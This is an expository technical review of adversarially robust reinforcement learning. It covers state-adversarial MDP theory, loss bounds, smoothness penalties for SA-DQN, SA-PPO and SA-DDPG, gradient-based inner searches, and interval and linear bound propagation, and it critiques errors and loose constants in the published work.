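*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an optimal policy is rarely missing in practice. The paper introduces a consistency assumption, which says that for every state *s*, each observation in B(s) has the same optimal actions as *s* in the ordinary MDP, without an adversary.

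If the assumption holds, an agent that follows the ordinary optimal policy picks an action that is optimal for the observation and therefore also for the true state, so the adversary cannot lower its return. No policy can do better under attack than the ordinary optimal policy does without one, so this policy is also best under attack in every state. It is deterministic and memoryless, and it gives up no natural reward to be robust.

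The three-state example violates the assumption, since the adversary can show S1 as S2 and the two states call for different actions. The car example from the previous section also violates it, since the car should stay put at 1 meter and drive forward at 2. Both examples are consistent with Li and colleagues' result, which applies only when the assumption holds.

Taken literally, the assumption that neighboring states share their optimal actions is very strong in a continuous state space. A chain of small steps connects any two states in a connected space, so the same actions would have to be optimal everywhere. In a task where the right action varies, the assumption can hold only if gaps larger than epsilon separate the states that need different actions.

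Li and colleagues accept that exceptions exist but argue that they are negligible. They prove that, if the optimal Q-values are continuous almost everywhere, the exceptional states all lie near states with tied optimal actions or near a set of zero volume. From this they estimate that the exceptional states have a volume of around εᵈ, where *d* is the number of state coordinates.

That estimate is too optimistic when the optimal action changes across a line or surface. In a unit square where the agent should go left in one half and right in the other, the dividing line has zero area, but the exceptions include every state within ε of it. These states form a strip of width 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the strip covers 2% of the square, while ε² would be 0.01%.

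High dimensions can make the problem worse. For example, if the pixels of a DQN input had independent random brightnesses between 0 and 1, and the best action depended on whether their average was above one half, changing every pixel by up to 1/255 could reverse the best action for about 98% of inputs. Real games do not work like this, but the example shows that a small epsilon does not by itself make the exceptions rare.

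The volume of the exceptions is also a poor measure of how much they matter, because an agent may spend most of its time among them. To balance a pole, an agent pushes one way when the pole leans left and the other way when it leans right. A good agent keeps the pole close to upright, where a small error in the measured angle can make it push the wrong way.

The assumption is more plausible for Atari games with small perturbations. Li and colleagues give examples in which FGSM and PGD changed a DQN agent's choice of action but did not change which action was optimal. In Pong, moving the ball changes some pixels by far more than 1/255, so a perturbation of that size does not make one ball position look like another. If no two frames that require different moves can produce the same altered image, a policy can in principle recover the right move from any altered image and lose no reward.

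An extended version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumption about the environment and instead allows the adversary to show only those observations in B(s) that have the same optimal actions as *s*. This guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but only by excluding the attacks that caused the difficulty. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference from an SA-MDP is negligible in complex environments, which again depends on the exceptions being rare. The paper also reports experiments on simulated robots with continuous actions, although its theory assumes a finite set of actions. With continuous actions, the optimal action often shifts slightly with every change of state, so neighboring states rarely share exactly the same one.

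Even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust in Atari games, DQN agents trained to approximate it are easy to fool. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. A network can have a very small average error in its Q-values and still be badly wrong in tiny regions scattered throughout the state space. The agent rarely enters these regions by chance, so it plays well. But if every state has such a region within epsilon, an adversary can always find an observation that makes the agent choose a bad action.

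In one constructed MDP, a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small average error and pick the wrong action in only a small share of states, yet be open to attack in all of them. If the largest error is small, by contrast, the states open to attack have a total size of only about 2ε. Even a perfect Q-function leaves about that much open to attack, because the consistency assumption fails near the point where the optimal action changes.

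## From a bound on lost reward to a training penalty

Since an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state, Zhang and colleagues turn to a more modest goal, which is to limit how much return an adversary can take from a given policy. Their Theorem 5 relates this loss to how much the policy's action probabilities can change within the perturbation set. Let V(s) be the policy's ordinary value, W(s) its value under the optimal adversary, and TV(s, ŝ) the total variation distance between its action probabilities for the observations *s* and *ŝ*. Then in every state

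V(s) − W(s) ≤ α × (the largest TV(s′, ŝ) over all states s′ and all ŝ in B(s′))

α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max |R|

where max |R| is the largest absolute value of any reward. Since α does not depend on the policy, a designer can lower this limit only by making the policy less sensitive to its observations.

For a policy that ignores its observations, such as the coin flip in the three-state example, the distance and the loss are both 0. But the theorem limits only the gap between V and W, which can be zero even when both are low. If the car in the parking example always drives forward, it hits the wall with or without an adversary. Training therefore still needs the ordinary objective to make the return high.

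### Why the bound holds

As in Theorem 1, we can treat the agent under attack as a second ordinary policy, π′(·|s) = π(·|ν(s)). If ν is the optimal adversary, the value of π′ is W. We then need to bound how much the values of two policies can differ when their action probabilities are close.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already solved this problem for another purpose. Their algorithm improves a policy in small steps while keeping some cost, such as damage to a robot, below a limit, so they needed to know how much harm a small step could do. Their Theorem 1 has two terms:

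- The first term counts the reward lost by acting differently in the states that the original policy visits. In one step this is at most 2 max |R| times the distance between the two policies. Over the whole discounted future it is 1/(1 − γ) times as much.
- The second term allows for the different states that the agent reaches because it acts differently. It is at most 2γ max |R|/(1 − γ)² times the average distance.

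The observation ν(s) always lies in B(s), so the distance between π and π′ in any state is at most the largest distance within B(s). Substituting that largest distance into both terms gives Theorem 5.

Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the first term. With this factor included, the two terms add up to the simpler constant α = 2 max |R|/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the constant is 20,000 instead of 19,802, so the correction hardly matters in practice.

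### How large alpha is

Suppose γ = 0.99 and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The published formula gives α = 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so no adversary can reduce a policy's return by more than 100. Theorem 5 is therefore informative only if the distance is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005, in every state. If a policy moves the paddle up with probability 0.90 on one true frame and 0.91 on an altered version of it, the distance is already 0.01 and the bound is 198.

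A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues asked whether γ/(1 − γ) could replace γ/(1 − γ)² in the formula, which would make α about a hundred times smaller. A result called the performance-difference lemma, which Achiam and colleagues also use, gives an exact expression for the loss:

V(s) − W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of Σₐ [π(a|s′) − π(a|ν(s′))] Q(s′, a)

The average is over the states *s′* that the agent visits under attack, with later visits discounted. In each state, the sum is at most the distance between the two sets of action probabilities times the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. With rewards between 0 and 1, that gap is at most 100, so the loss is at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 times the largest distance. This bound barely helps, because the distance must still be below 0.01 for it to be informative.

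A simple example shows that no general bound can be much better. A robot walks along a cliff edge and earns 1 per step until it falls, after which it earns nothing. It never steps off when it sees its true position, but the worst false position makes it step off with probability δ. Its expected loss *L* satisfies

L = 100δ + 0.99(1 − δ)L, so L = 100δ/(0.01 + 0.99δ)

For δ = 0.001 the loss is 9.1, and the lemma's bound is 10. For δ = 0.01 the robot loses half its return. The robot can fall at any of the roughly 100 steps that count, and a fall reduces its return by up to 100, so for small δ the loss is close to 100 × 100 × δ. The answer to the reviewer's question is therefore no. If the robot earned −1 per step after falling, the loss for very small δ would approach 20,000δ, slightly above the bound given by the published α.

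Mistakes do less harm in most tasks than at a cliff edge, but a bound that covers every MDP has to cover the cliff edge too. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, nevertheless use α in what they call a certified robustness bound. They study pruning, the removal of weights from a network, and replace the distance in Theorem 5 with a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. They acknowledge that the result can be loose. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation 1, ε = 0.075 and the same γ and rewards as above, the bound falls below 100 only if the network's output changes by less than about 0.17 per unit of change in its input.

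Theorem 5 is therefore a reason to make a policy less sensitive to small changes in its observations, but it does not guarantee a trained agent's return in any realistic case.

### From the maximum over states to a sum

A training algorithm cannot compute the largest distance over all states, because it only has data from the states the agent visits. Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum with a sum over sampled states, but keep the maximum over observations within each B(s). They note that TRPO uses a similar replacement.

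The theory partly supports replacing the maximum with a sum, although a reviewer remarked that the two can behave very differently. The bound of Achiam and colleagues uses the average distance over the states that the unattacked policy visits, and Pedley and colleagues state the SA-MDP bound in this form. An average is enough because the first harmful action has to happen in a state that the agent would have reached without the attack. The second term of the bound covers what happens after that action.

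However, the average has to be as small as the maximum did. If an adversary can completely change the agent's action in one visited state out of 200, the average distance is 0.005, and the bound again allows a loss of about 100. Training also uses a finite sample of states, so a network can be robust around every sampled state and still be vulnerable around others, including the unfamiliar states that an attack leads to.

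### From total variation to KL divergence

For policies such as PPO's, Zhang and colleagues also replace total variation with KL divergence, using Pinsker's inequality, the square-root bound described earlier. The table shows how much looser this makes the bound when an altered observation shifts the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian policy, with the shift measured in units of the policy's standard deviation σ.

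| Shift of the mean | KL divergence | Pinsker bound | True total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1σ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 3σ | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

For small shifts the bound is about 25% too high. For large ones it can exceed 1, the highest possible total variation.

The more important difference is that the penalty uses the KL divergence itself, while the Pinsker bound uses its square root. KL grows with the square of the shift, so the penalty is steep for large shifts and almost flat for tiny ones. To keep the Pinsker bound below 0.005, the KL divergence must be below 0.00005, which corresponds to a shift of 0.01σ. The penalty is so small there that training does little to reduce the shift further. Training with the penalty therefore removes large changes in the agent's actions but is unlikely to make the shifts small enough for Theorem 5 to be informative.

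### The weight kappa

The agent minimizes its ordinary training loss plus κ (kappa) times the robustness penalty. In principle, α could set the weight, because V(s) minus the right-hand side of Theorem 5 is a lower bound on the return under attack, and a designer could try to maximize that bound directly. But with α near 20,000, a distance of 0.005 would produce a penalty as large as the entire return, so training would strongly favor policies that ignore their observations. Achiam and colleagues had a similar problem with their own algorithm. They found that the penalties in their theory become very steep when γ is close to 1, so they used a fixed limit on each policy change instead.

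Zhang and colleagues chose κ by trial. For PPO they searched six values from 0.003 to 1. For DDPG they searched from 0.1 to 3 on two simple tasks, Inverted Pendulum and Reacher, and from 30 to 1,000 on the others. These numbers are not comparable between algorithms because the penalties and training losses have different scales. But even for DDPG alone, the largest value is 10,000 times the smallest, and Theorem 5 does not help narrow the range.

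The parking example shows the effect of κ. The car should stay put at 1 meter from the wall and drive forward at 2, but a GPS error can make either distance look like the other. With κ = 0, the car learns to park correctly, but an adversary can make it crash. With a very large κ, it has to take the same action at every reading, because B(2) contains all three distances. The penalty is equally low whether the car always stays or always drives forward, so staying is better only because of the rewards. A car that always stays never crashes, but it earns nothing when it starts 2 or 3 meters away.

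A reviewer asked about this kind of task, where a policy needs to change sharply between neighboring states. An intermediate penalty weight gives a compromise, and the best choice depends on how likely the designer thinks an attack is.

### The penalty for PPO

Let μ(s) be the mean action that PPO's network outputs. Zhang and colleagues assume that the standard deviation σⱼ of each action coordinate *j* is the same in every state. The KL divergence between the policies at *s* and *ŝ* then depends only on the two means, and the penalty is

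R_PPO = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σⱼ [(μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s))/σⱼ]²

For a robot with two joints, suppose the worst observation shifts the mean force on one joint by 0.2 and on the other by 0.1, and both standard deviations are 0.5. Dividing each shift by its standard deviation gives 0.4 and 0.2, so this state adds ½ × (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.1 to the penalty. If both standard deviations were 0.1, the same shifts would add 2.5, because they would be larger relative to the policy's randomness.

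This penalty applies to the random policy used in training. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), researchers usually run the trained agent without that randomness. Its actions are then deterministic, and the KL divergence that the penalty kept small no longer describes the agent in use. A small shift in the policy's mean still changes the action only slightly, but whether the agent loses much reward depends on the task.

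### The penalty for DDPG

DDPG's policy is deterministic from the start. Total variation is useless for it, because the distance is 1 whenever two actions differ, even by a millionth. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyze a smoothed policy, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the action. Their Theorem 6 gives the distance between two smoothed policies as

TV ≈ √(2/π) × d/σ

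Here *d* is the straight-line distance between the actions π(s) and π(ŝ), and the π under the root is the number 3.14. The approximation is accurate when *d* is small compared with σ. The penalty follows directly:

R_DDPG = √(2/π) × (1/σ) × Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖

The agent can leave the noise out until test time, so training only has to keep the actions themselves close together. More noise reduces the distance between the smoothed policies, but it also makes the agent's movements less precise. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent acts without noise.

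Theorem 6 also defines total variation differently from Theorem 5. Its proof omits the factor of 1/2 that the proof of Theorem 5 applies to the sum of the absolute differences. If the action moves by 0.01 and σ is 0.1, Theorem 6 gives a distance of 0.08, while Theorem 5's definition gives 0.04. This doesn't affect training, because the factor of 2, σ and √(2/π) are constants that only rescale the penalty, and tuning κ compensates for them.

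Unlike the PPO penalty, the DDPG penalty uses the size of the shift without squaring it, so it weakens more slowly as shifts get smaller. Halving a shift halves the DDPG penalty but cuts the PPO penalty to a quarter.

### The penalty for DQN

For a DQN agent, whose distance is always 0 or 1, a single state in which an adversary can change the action makes Theorem 5 uninformative. A distance that jumps from 0 to 1 also gives no gradient for training. Zhang and colleagues instead penalize the margin between Q-values. If a*(s) is the agent's action for the true observation, the penalty is

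R_DQN = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a*(s) of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*(s))], −c }

where *c* is a small positive constant. The expression in square brackets is positive when another action overtakes a*(s).

For example, suppose the agent moves up on a clean Pong frame, but on the worst altered frame the network gives 0.7 to "up" and 0.8 to "down". The penalty for this frame is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Training might change those values to 0.9 and 0.5, which makes the difference −0.4. With *c* = 0.3, the penalty stops at −0.3, so widening the margin beyond 0.3 doesn't reduce it further. Without this floor, the network could keep lowering the penalty by pushing the Q-values apart, even though they are supposed to estimate real returns.

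If *h* is the penalty for one state, the total variation distance there is at most 1 + h/c. When the action can change, *h* is at least 0, so the bound is at least 1, the largest possible distance. Otherwise the distance is 0, and the bound is at least 0 because *h* is at least −c. Lowering the penalty therefore lowers an upper bound on the distance.

However, requiring a margin can conflict with the task. When the ball in Pong is far away, moving up and moving down may be worth almost the same. The ordinary DQN loss then pulls their Q-values together, while the penalty pushes them apart until the margin reaches *c*. The penalty also favors whichever action the network currently ranks highest, so early in training it may reinforce a bad action.

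### Similar penalties for classifiers

Researchers had already used penalties of this form for image classifiers. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) introduced one to reduce overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) developed the method further. The method searches near each image for the small change that most alters the predicted label probabilities, then penalizes the difference between the two predictions. According to *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019), this difference is measured by the KL divergence.

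TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), uses a similar penalty to defend classifiers against attacks. The paper splits a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and an additional error on images near a decision boundary. Its training loss has a term for each, and a weight balances them. An agent's return under attack is likewise its ordinary return V minus the loss V − W.

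A reviewer called Zhang and colleagues' method "exactly the same regularizer" as virtual adversarial training. This is nearly right for PPO, since replacing the label probabilities with a Gaussian distribution over actions gives the PPO penalty. The DDPG and DQN versions needed more adaptation. Zhang and colleagues respond in their paper that the earlier penalties come from settings unrelated to reinforcement learning, and that SA-MDP theory justifies using one in reinforcement learning. Because Theorem 5 is so loose, the theory explains why the penalty is reasonable but adds little evidence that it works.

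The penalty also suits reinforcement learning. Virtual adversarial training needs no labels, so it can be used with an agent, which has none for its actions. The altered observations are used only to compute the penalty, and the agent acts on true observations when it collects data. Attacks therefore cannot spoil the training data, whereas they did in the early adversarial training of DQN.

Zhang and colleagues mention two other groups that worked on smoothness penalties at about the same time. One applied its penalty only to DQN, and the other aimed to improve generalization rather than robustness.

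### Similar actions can have very different costs

All three penalties use closeness of actions as a substitute for closeness of returns. Liang and colleagues object that this ignores the environment. They describe two agents that take different routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both get home safely when nobody interferes, and training may have made their policies equally smooth. But a tiny change of direction near the bomb is fatal, while the same change on the other route hardly matters. The penalty makes an agent steadier on either route but doesn't encourage it to choose the safer one.

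It also counts a change of action equally in every state. Liang and colleagues propose multiplying each state's penalty by a weight

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is large when a bad action would be costly. In Pong, they found that a trained DQN network gave a high weight to a state with the ball close to the agent's paddle, and a low weight to one in which the choice of move made little difference to future reward. With continuous actions they find the highest and lowest Q-values approximately, using 50 steps of gradient descent.

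The performance-difference lemma supports this weight. It bounds the loss in each state by the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, and w(s) is that gap. The factor of 10,000 comes from assuming the gap is 100 everywhere. If it were only 1 in most states, the same distances would reduce reward far less than the bound in Theorem 5. The penalty only partly matches the lemma, though, because the lemma averages over states visited under attack, while training usually samples states visited without one. The weight also counts the worst action even when no observation in B(s) would make the agent take it.

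To steer the agent away from the bomb, Liang and colleagues add a separate term to the training loss. A second value network estimates the return under the worst attack, considering only actions that false observations could induce, and the added term trains the policy to prefer actions with high estimates. They call the complete method WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning).

The original penalty is still useful despite their objection, and their own method keeps a weighted version of it. If a policy's actions vary less within B(s), the adversary can induce fewer actions, which raises the worst-case return. Removing the penalty from their method made the agent less robust on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adding the state weights improved robustness both for their method and for PPO trained with Zhang and colleagues'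 penalty.

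## Training against gradient attacks

All three penalties need an inner maximization, a search through B(s) for the observation that changes the network's output most. This maximum has no simple formula for a neural network, so training has to approximate it for each sampled state. One way is to run a gradient attack on the current network and compute the penalty at the observation the attack finds.

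Zhang and colleagues use PGD for SA-DQN. They use SGLD, a gradient search with added random noise, for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG. Strictly, "the PGD variant" therefore refers only to a version of SA-DQN, and the continuous-control counterpart is the SGLD variant. The paper once labels the PGD version of SA-DQN "SGLD", in its list of training times.

### One update of SA-DQN

The agent plays on true frames and stores its experience as usual. An update then runs as follows:

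1. Draw 32 stored transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the replay memory.
2. For each *s*, record the greedy action a*(s), which has the highest Q-value on the true frame.
3. Use PGD to search B(s) for the altered frame ŝ that gives another action the largest lead over a*(s).
4. Compute the hinge penalty at ŝ, which is that lead, or −c if the lead is below −c.
5. Compute the temporal-difference loss, DQN's ordinary loss, from the gap between Q(s, a) and its target.
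6. Add κ times the penalty to that loss, average over the batch, and take one gradient step on the network's weights.

Suppose a stored Pong transition has the action "down". On the true frame, the network assigns a value of 0.6 to "down", and the target is 0.7. For small errors the loss is half the squared error, here 0.005. The network assigns 0.8 to "up" on the same frame, so the greedy action is "up", even though the stored action is "down". PGD finds an altered frame on which "up" gets 0.7 and "down" gets 0.8, so the penalty is the difference, 0.1. With κ = 0.01, the penalty adds 0.001 to the loss, for a total of 0.006.

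The penalty affects training more than its share of the loss suggests. The ordinary loss has a gradient with respect to a Q-value equal in size to the error, so it shrinks as the estimate improves. The penalty's gradient with respect to each of the two Q-values at ŝ stays at size κ until the greedy action's Q-value exceeds the other by *c*. With κ = 0.01, the two gradients are the same size once the error has shrunk to 0.01.

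The search in step 3 has to maximize the lead rather than the hinge penalty, because the penalty's gradient is zero wherever the lead is below −c. The printed algorithm's formula for this search mistakenly subtracts Q(ŝ, a*(s)) from itself, which gives 0 for every observation. The penalty formula on the next line shows the intended expression.

In step 6, ŝ stays fixed while the weights change. If PGD has found the single worst observation, holding ŝ fixed gives the correct gradient of the true penalty, by Danskin's theorem. If PGD has found some other observation, the gradient step reduces the lead there, which may or may not help at the worst one.

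Zhang and colleagues don't state how many PGD steps they use in training or whether the search starts at a random point.

### One update of SA-PPO and SA-DDPG

SA-PPO begins each round like ordinary PPO. The agent takes 2,048 steps in the simulator, updates its value network, and estimates which actions did better than expected. For each true observation *s* in this data, SGLD then searches for the ŝ whose action distribution has the largest KL divergence from the one at *s*. The algorithm adds κ times these divergences to the policy's loss and goes through the data ten times in groups of 64, for 320 updates per round.

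SA-DDPG draws a batch from its replay memory and updates its critic as usual. It then uses SGLD to search for the perturbed observations that change the actor's actions most. The actor is updated to raise the critic's estimate for its actions, with a penalty on the size of that change. Neither SA-DDPG nor SA-PPO applies this penalty to the network that estimates values.

The printed algorithms for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG each contain a sign error. SA-PPO minimizes the objective that PPO should maximize, which would make better actions less likely. SA-DDPG adds the penalty's gradient to the gradient that raises Q, so each update would push the penalty up as well. A correct implementation must reverse the sign of the PPO objective and of the DDPG penalty.

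### Why a plain gradient search cannot start

In PPO, the penalty for a state depends on the squared shift of the mean action between *s* and ŝ. With a single action coordinate, this is

R(ŝ) = [(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ]²

and its gradient with respect to the observation is

2 × (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ² × (the gradient of μ at ŝ)

At the true observation, ŝ = s, the penalty has its lowest possible value and the middle factor is zero, however steep μ is. A PGD search that starts there computes a gradient of zero and never moves. It would return a penalty of 0 for every state, so training would not make a fragile policy more robust.

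The DDPG penalty doesn't square the shift, so it has a sharp point at *s* instead of a flat minimum. The gradient is undefined there, so the search also has no direction to follow. DQN avoids this problem because its search maximizes the difference between two actions' Q-values, which normally has a nonzero gradient at the true frame.

Methods that also use the curvature of the penalty could find a way out of the valley, but Zhang and colleagues avoid them because they are more expensive. SGLD needs only gradients. It repeats the update

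ŝ ← proj[ŝ + η∇R(ŝ) + √(2η/β) ξ]

where η is the step size, ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every coordinate, β sets the amount of noise, and proj moves the result back into B(s) if it has left. On the first step the gradient is zero and the noise alone moves the observation. After that, the gradient can take over. The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, which would send the search back down to *s*.

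### How much noise

The paper calls β an inverse temperature where it introduces the formula, and a temperature where it gives the value, 0.00001. The difference is enormous, as the settings for Hopper show. There ε is 0.075 and the step size is a tenth of that, 0.0075. If 0.00001 is an inverse temperature, as the formula requires, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.0075/0.00001) ≈ 39

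This noise is more than 500 times ε, so nearly every step would move every coordinate to a random edge of B(s), and the gradient would have little effect. If 0.00001 is the temperature, then β is 100,000 and the noise is about 0.0004, or half a percent of ε, so the gradient guides the search only under this second reading.

With so little noise, the search stays very close to *s* at first, where the gradient is nearly zero, so steps proportional to the gradient would barely move it. When Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of search to attack trained agents, they keep only the sign of the noisy gradient and move each coordinate by the full η. Ten steps of ε/10 are just enough to reach the edge of B(s). Training uses the same step size, so it probably uses only the sign too.

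A coordinate whose first step goes in the wrong direction can't reach ε. Even if the other nine steps are right, it ends at 0.8ε. SA-DDPG takes only five steps of ε/5, so the same mistake leaves the coordinate at 0.6ε.

### Schedules and settings

| | SA-DQN | SA-PPO | SA-DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | PGD | SGLD | SGLD |
| Steps per search | Not stated | 10 | 5 |
| Training without the penalty | First 1.5 million steps | None | First 1 million steps |
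| Epsilon rises from 0 | Next 4 million steps | First three quarters of training | Next 0.5 million steps |
| Training at the target epsilon | Last 0.5 million steps | Last quarter of training | Last 0.5 million steps |
| Target epsilon | 1/255 | 0.05 or 0.075 | 0.05 to 1.5, depending on the task |
| Values of κ tried | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.003 to 1 | 0.1 to 3 on two simple tasks, 30 to 1,000 on the others |

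Ten SGLD steps are sufficient for both PPO and DDPG, according to one appendix, but the detailed settings for DDPG list five. The extra steps don't slow training in proportion to their number, because the simulator takes up most of the time in many of these tasks.

For the simulated robots, epsilon applies to normalized observations. In SA-DDPG, its unit is each coordinate's standard deviation, measured while an ordinary DDPG agent performs the task. An epsilon of 0.075 therefore allows an error of up to 7.5% of a standard deviation, whether the coordinate is a joint angle or a velocity. The largest value, 1.5 for Reacher, allows errors of up to one and a half standard deviations.

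Raising epsilon gradually gives the agent time to learn the task before it has to resist large alterations. When epsilon is 0, B(s) contains only the true observation, and the PPO and DDPG penalties vanish. The DQN penalty remains because it still requires a margin of *c* on the true frame. Leaving it out for the first 1.5 million steps keeps it from reinforcing the untrained network's bad choices.

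Under this schedule, SA-DQN also spends only the last 8% of its training at the full epsilon, compared with a quarter for the other two algorithms. Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames to limit computation, while most DQN papers use 20 million. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which they normally refreshed every 2,000 steps. On the game RoadRunner, they refreshed it every 32,000 steps because SA-DQN converged better that way.

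### A search that misses the worst observation

A network with one input *x* is enough to show how a gradient search can fail. The agent has two actions, the true reading is 0, and the adversary may show anything from −1 to 1. The lead of the other action over the greedy one is

g(x) = −1 + 0.6 relu(x) + 1.5 relu(−x)

where relu(z) is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent changes its action when *g* is positive. To the right of 0, *g* rises slowly and reaches only −0.4 at x = 1. To the left it rises faster, becomes positive beyond x = −2/3, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at x = −1.

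| Start of the search | Slope there | End | Lead found |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right of 0 | 0.6 | x = 1 | −0.4 |
| Exactly at 0 | 0 (the usual software convention) | x = 0 | −1 |
| To the left of 0 | −1.5 | x = −1 | 0.5 |

A search that starts on the right follows the slope to x = 1, where the greedy action is still ahead, so the state is labeled safe. More steps wouldn't help, because moving left from there lowers *g* until the search crosses 0.

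The effect on training depends on *c*. With *c* = 0.3, the lead of −0.4 is below the floor of −0.3, so the penalty is −0.3 and has no gradient. The update does nothing to protect this state, although an adversary can flip the action. With *c* = 1, the penalty has a gradient, but at x = 1 it involves only the constant −1 and the weight 0.6, and training lowers both. Lowering the constant also helps a little on the left, but the weight of 1.5 that causes the danger doesn't change.

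A gradient attack can't find a value above the true maximum over B(s), so it gives a lower bound on the true penalty, and reducing that bound need not reduce the penalty. Suppose an update changes the weight 0.6 to 0.2 and the weight 1.5 to 1.9. The value found by the search on the right falls from −0.4 to −0.8, but the true maximum rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In a large network, the same weights affect the output at many observations, so an update that helps at one can do harm at another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the value SGLD finds can be far below the true maximum, and that minimizing this value doesn't guarantee a lower maximum. Both limitations also apply to PGD.

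The training loss also doesn't show whether the network has become less sensitive or its worst observations have become harder to find, because either change lowers the penalty computed from the search.

### What random starts and noise can do

A search that starts at a random point between −1 and 1 finds the worst observation half the time. A random point without any search would land in the dangerous region only one time in six, so following the gradient is still worthwhile. If the algorithm searches from five independent starts and keeps the worst result, it misses the worst observation about 3% of the time. With ten starts, it misses about once in a thousand. Each start requires a full search.

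Training can spread these starts across batches, with only one search per batch. The same state, or one much like it, comes up in many batches, and a search from a new random start each time would reach the left side in about half of them. Those updates would lower the weight of 1.5. A search that always started just to the right of 0 would miss the left side every time.

Random starts help less when the search succeeds only from a small part of B(s). If it had to start on the correct side in each of 20 coordinates, a random start would succeed about once in a million attempts. The odds are usually better on real networks, because an attack rarely needs every coordinate to be right to do harm, but this is not guaranteed.

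SGLD's noise acts mainly as a random start. Suppose the same network controls a PPO agent whose mean action is 0.6 relu(x) + 1.5 relu(−x), with a standard deviation of 1. The squared shift is 0.36 at x = 1 and 2.25 at x = −1. SGLD starts at 0, and the noise sends the first step left or right with equal probability. If the step goes right, to x = 0.1, the gradient is about five times the typical noise at a temperature of 0.00001, so the search almost always continues to x = 1 and returns 0.36, less than a sixth of the true maximum.

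In principle, Langevin noise can also carry a search out of a shallow local maximum. A higher temperature would let this search cross to the left more often, but would make it less likely to finish at the edge, where the penalty is highest. Running the search for any finite number of noisy steps still does not give an upper bound.

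## Training against guaranteed upper bounds

Training can compute an upper bound on the penalty over all of B(s) and adjust the network to lower that bound, instead of searching for the worst observation. A low bound guarantees a low penalty for every observation in B(s), which a low value from a gradient attack does not. But the bound may be far above the true maximum, and lowering it then makes the network lose useful behavior to prevent penalties that no observation in B(s) can produce.

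### Relaxing the activations

A network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer computes *z* = *Wx* + *b* from its input *x*, where *W* is a matrix of weights and *b* is a vector of constants. The activation function, usually ReLU, then changes each entry of *z* separately.

If the network had only linear layers, the largest output over B(s) would be easy to find, because the adversary would move each coordinate by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign.

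The activations make the maximization hard. The graph of relu(*z*) is not a convex set, because it contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5). As a result, the maximization can have several local maxima. The one-input network of the previous section has two, one at each end of B(s).

A convex relaxation replaces the activation's bent line with a convex region that contains it, and allows any pair of input and output values in that region. The relaxed network allows every combination of values that the real network can produce, and some that it cannot. Its highest output is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum.

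Only units whose input can be either positive or negative over the observations in B(s), which researchers call unstable, need this treatment. If a unit's input is positive for every observation in B(s), ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if it is always negative, ReLU outputs 0.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest region is a rectangle. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints *m* and half-widths *r*, its outputs have

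m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The limits are m′ − r′ and m′ + r′. Relu never decreases, so IBP applies it to both limits to get the limits of its output.

The one-input network was

g(x) = −1 + 0.6 relu(x) + 1.5 relu(−x)

for *x* between −1 and 1, where *g* is another action's lead over the greedy one. IBP bounds it as follows:

1. The first layer computes *x* and −*x*, which both lie between −1 and 1.
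2. Both relu outputs lie between 0 and 1, so each has midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5.
3. The output has midpoint −1 + 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.05 and half-width 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05.

The upper bound is therefore 1.1, while the true maximum is 0.5. Reaching 1.1 would require both ReLU units to output 1, so *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at once. IBP tracks the range of each unit but not how the units depend on each other.

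*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out that this error grows as the bounds pass through the layers. For example, suppose a network has ten linear layers, each of which outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs. Each pair of layers doubles its inputs, so all ten multiply the original inputs by 32. But IBP doubles the half-width of the bounds at every layer, which multiplies it by 1,024.

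### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of these dependencies by bounding each unstable relu between two straight lines. If the unit's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the bent line:

relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is relu(z) ≥ αz, where CROWN sets α to 1 if *u* is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise.

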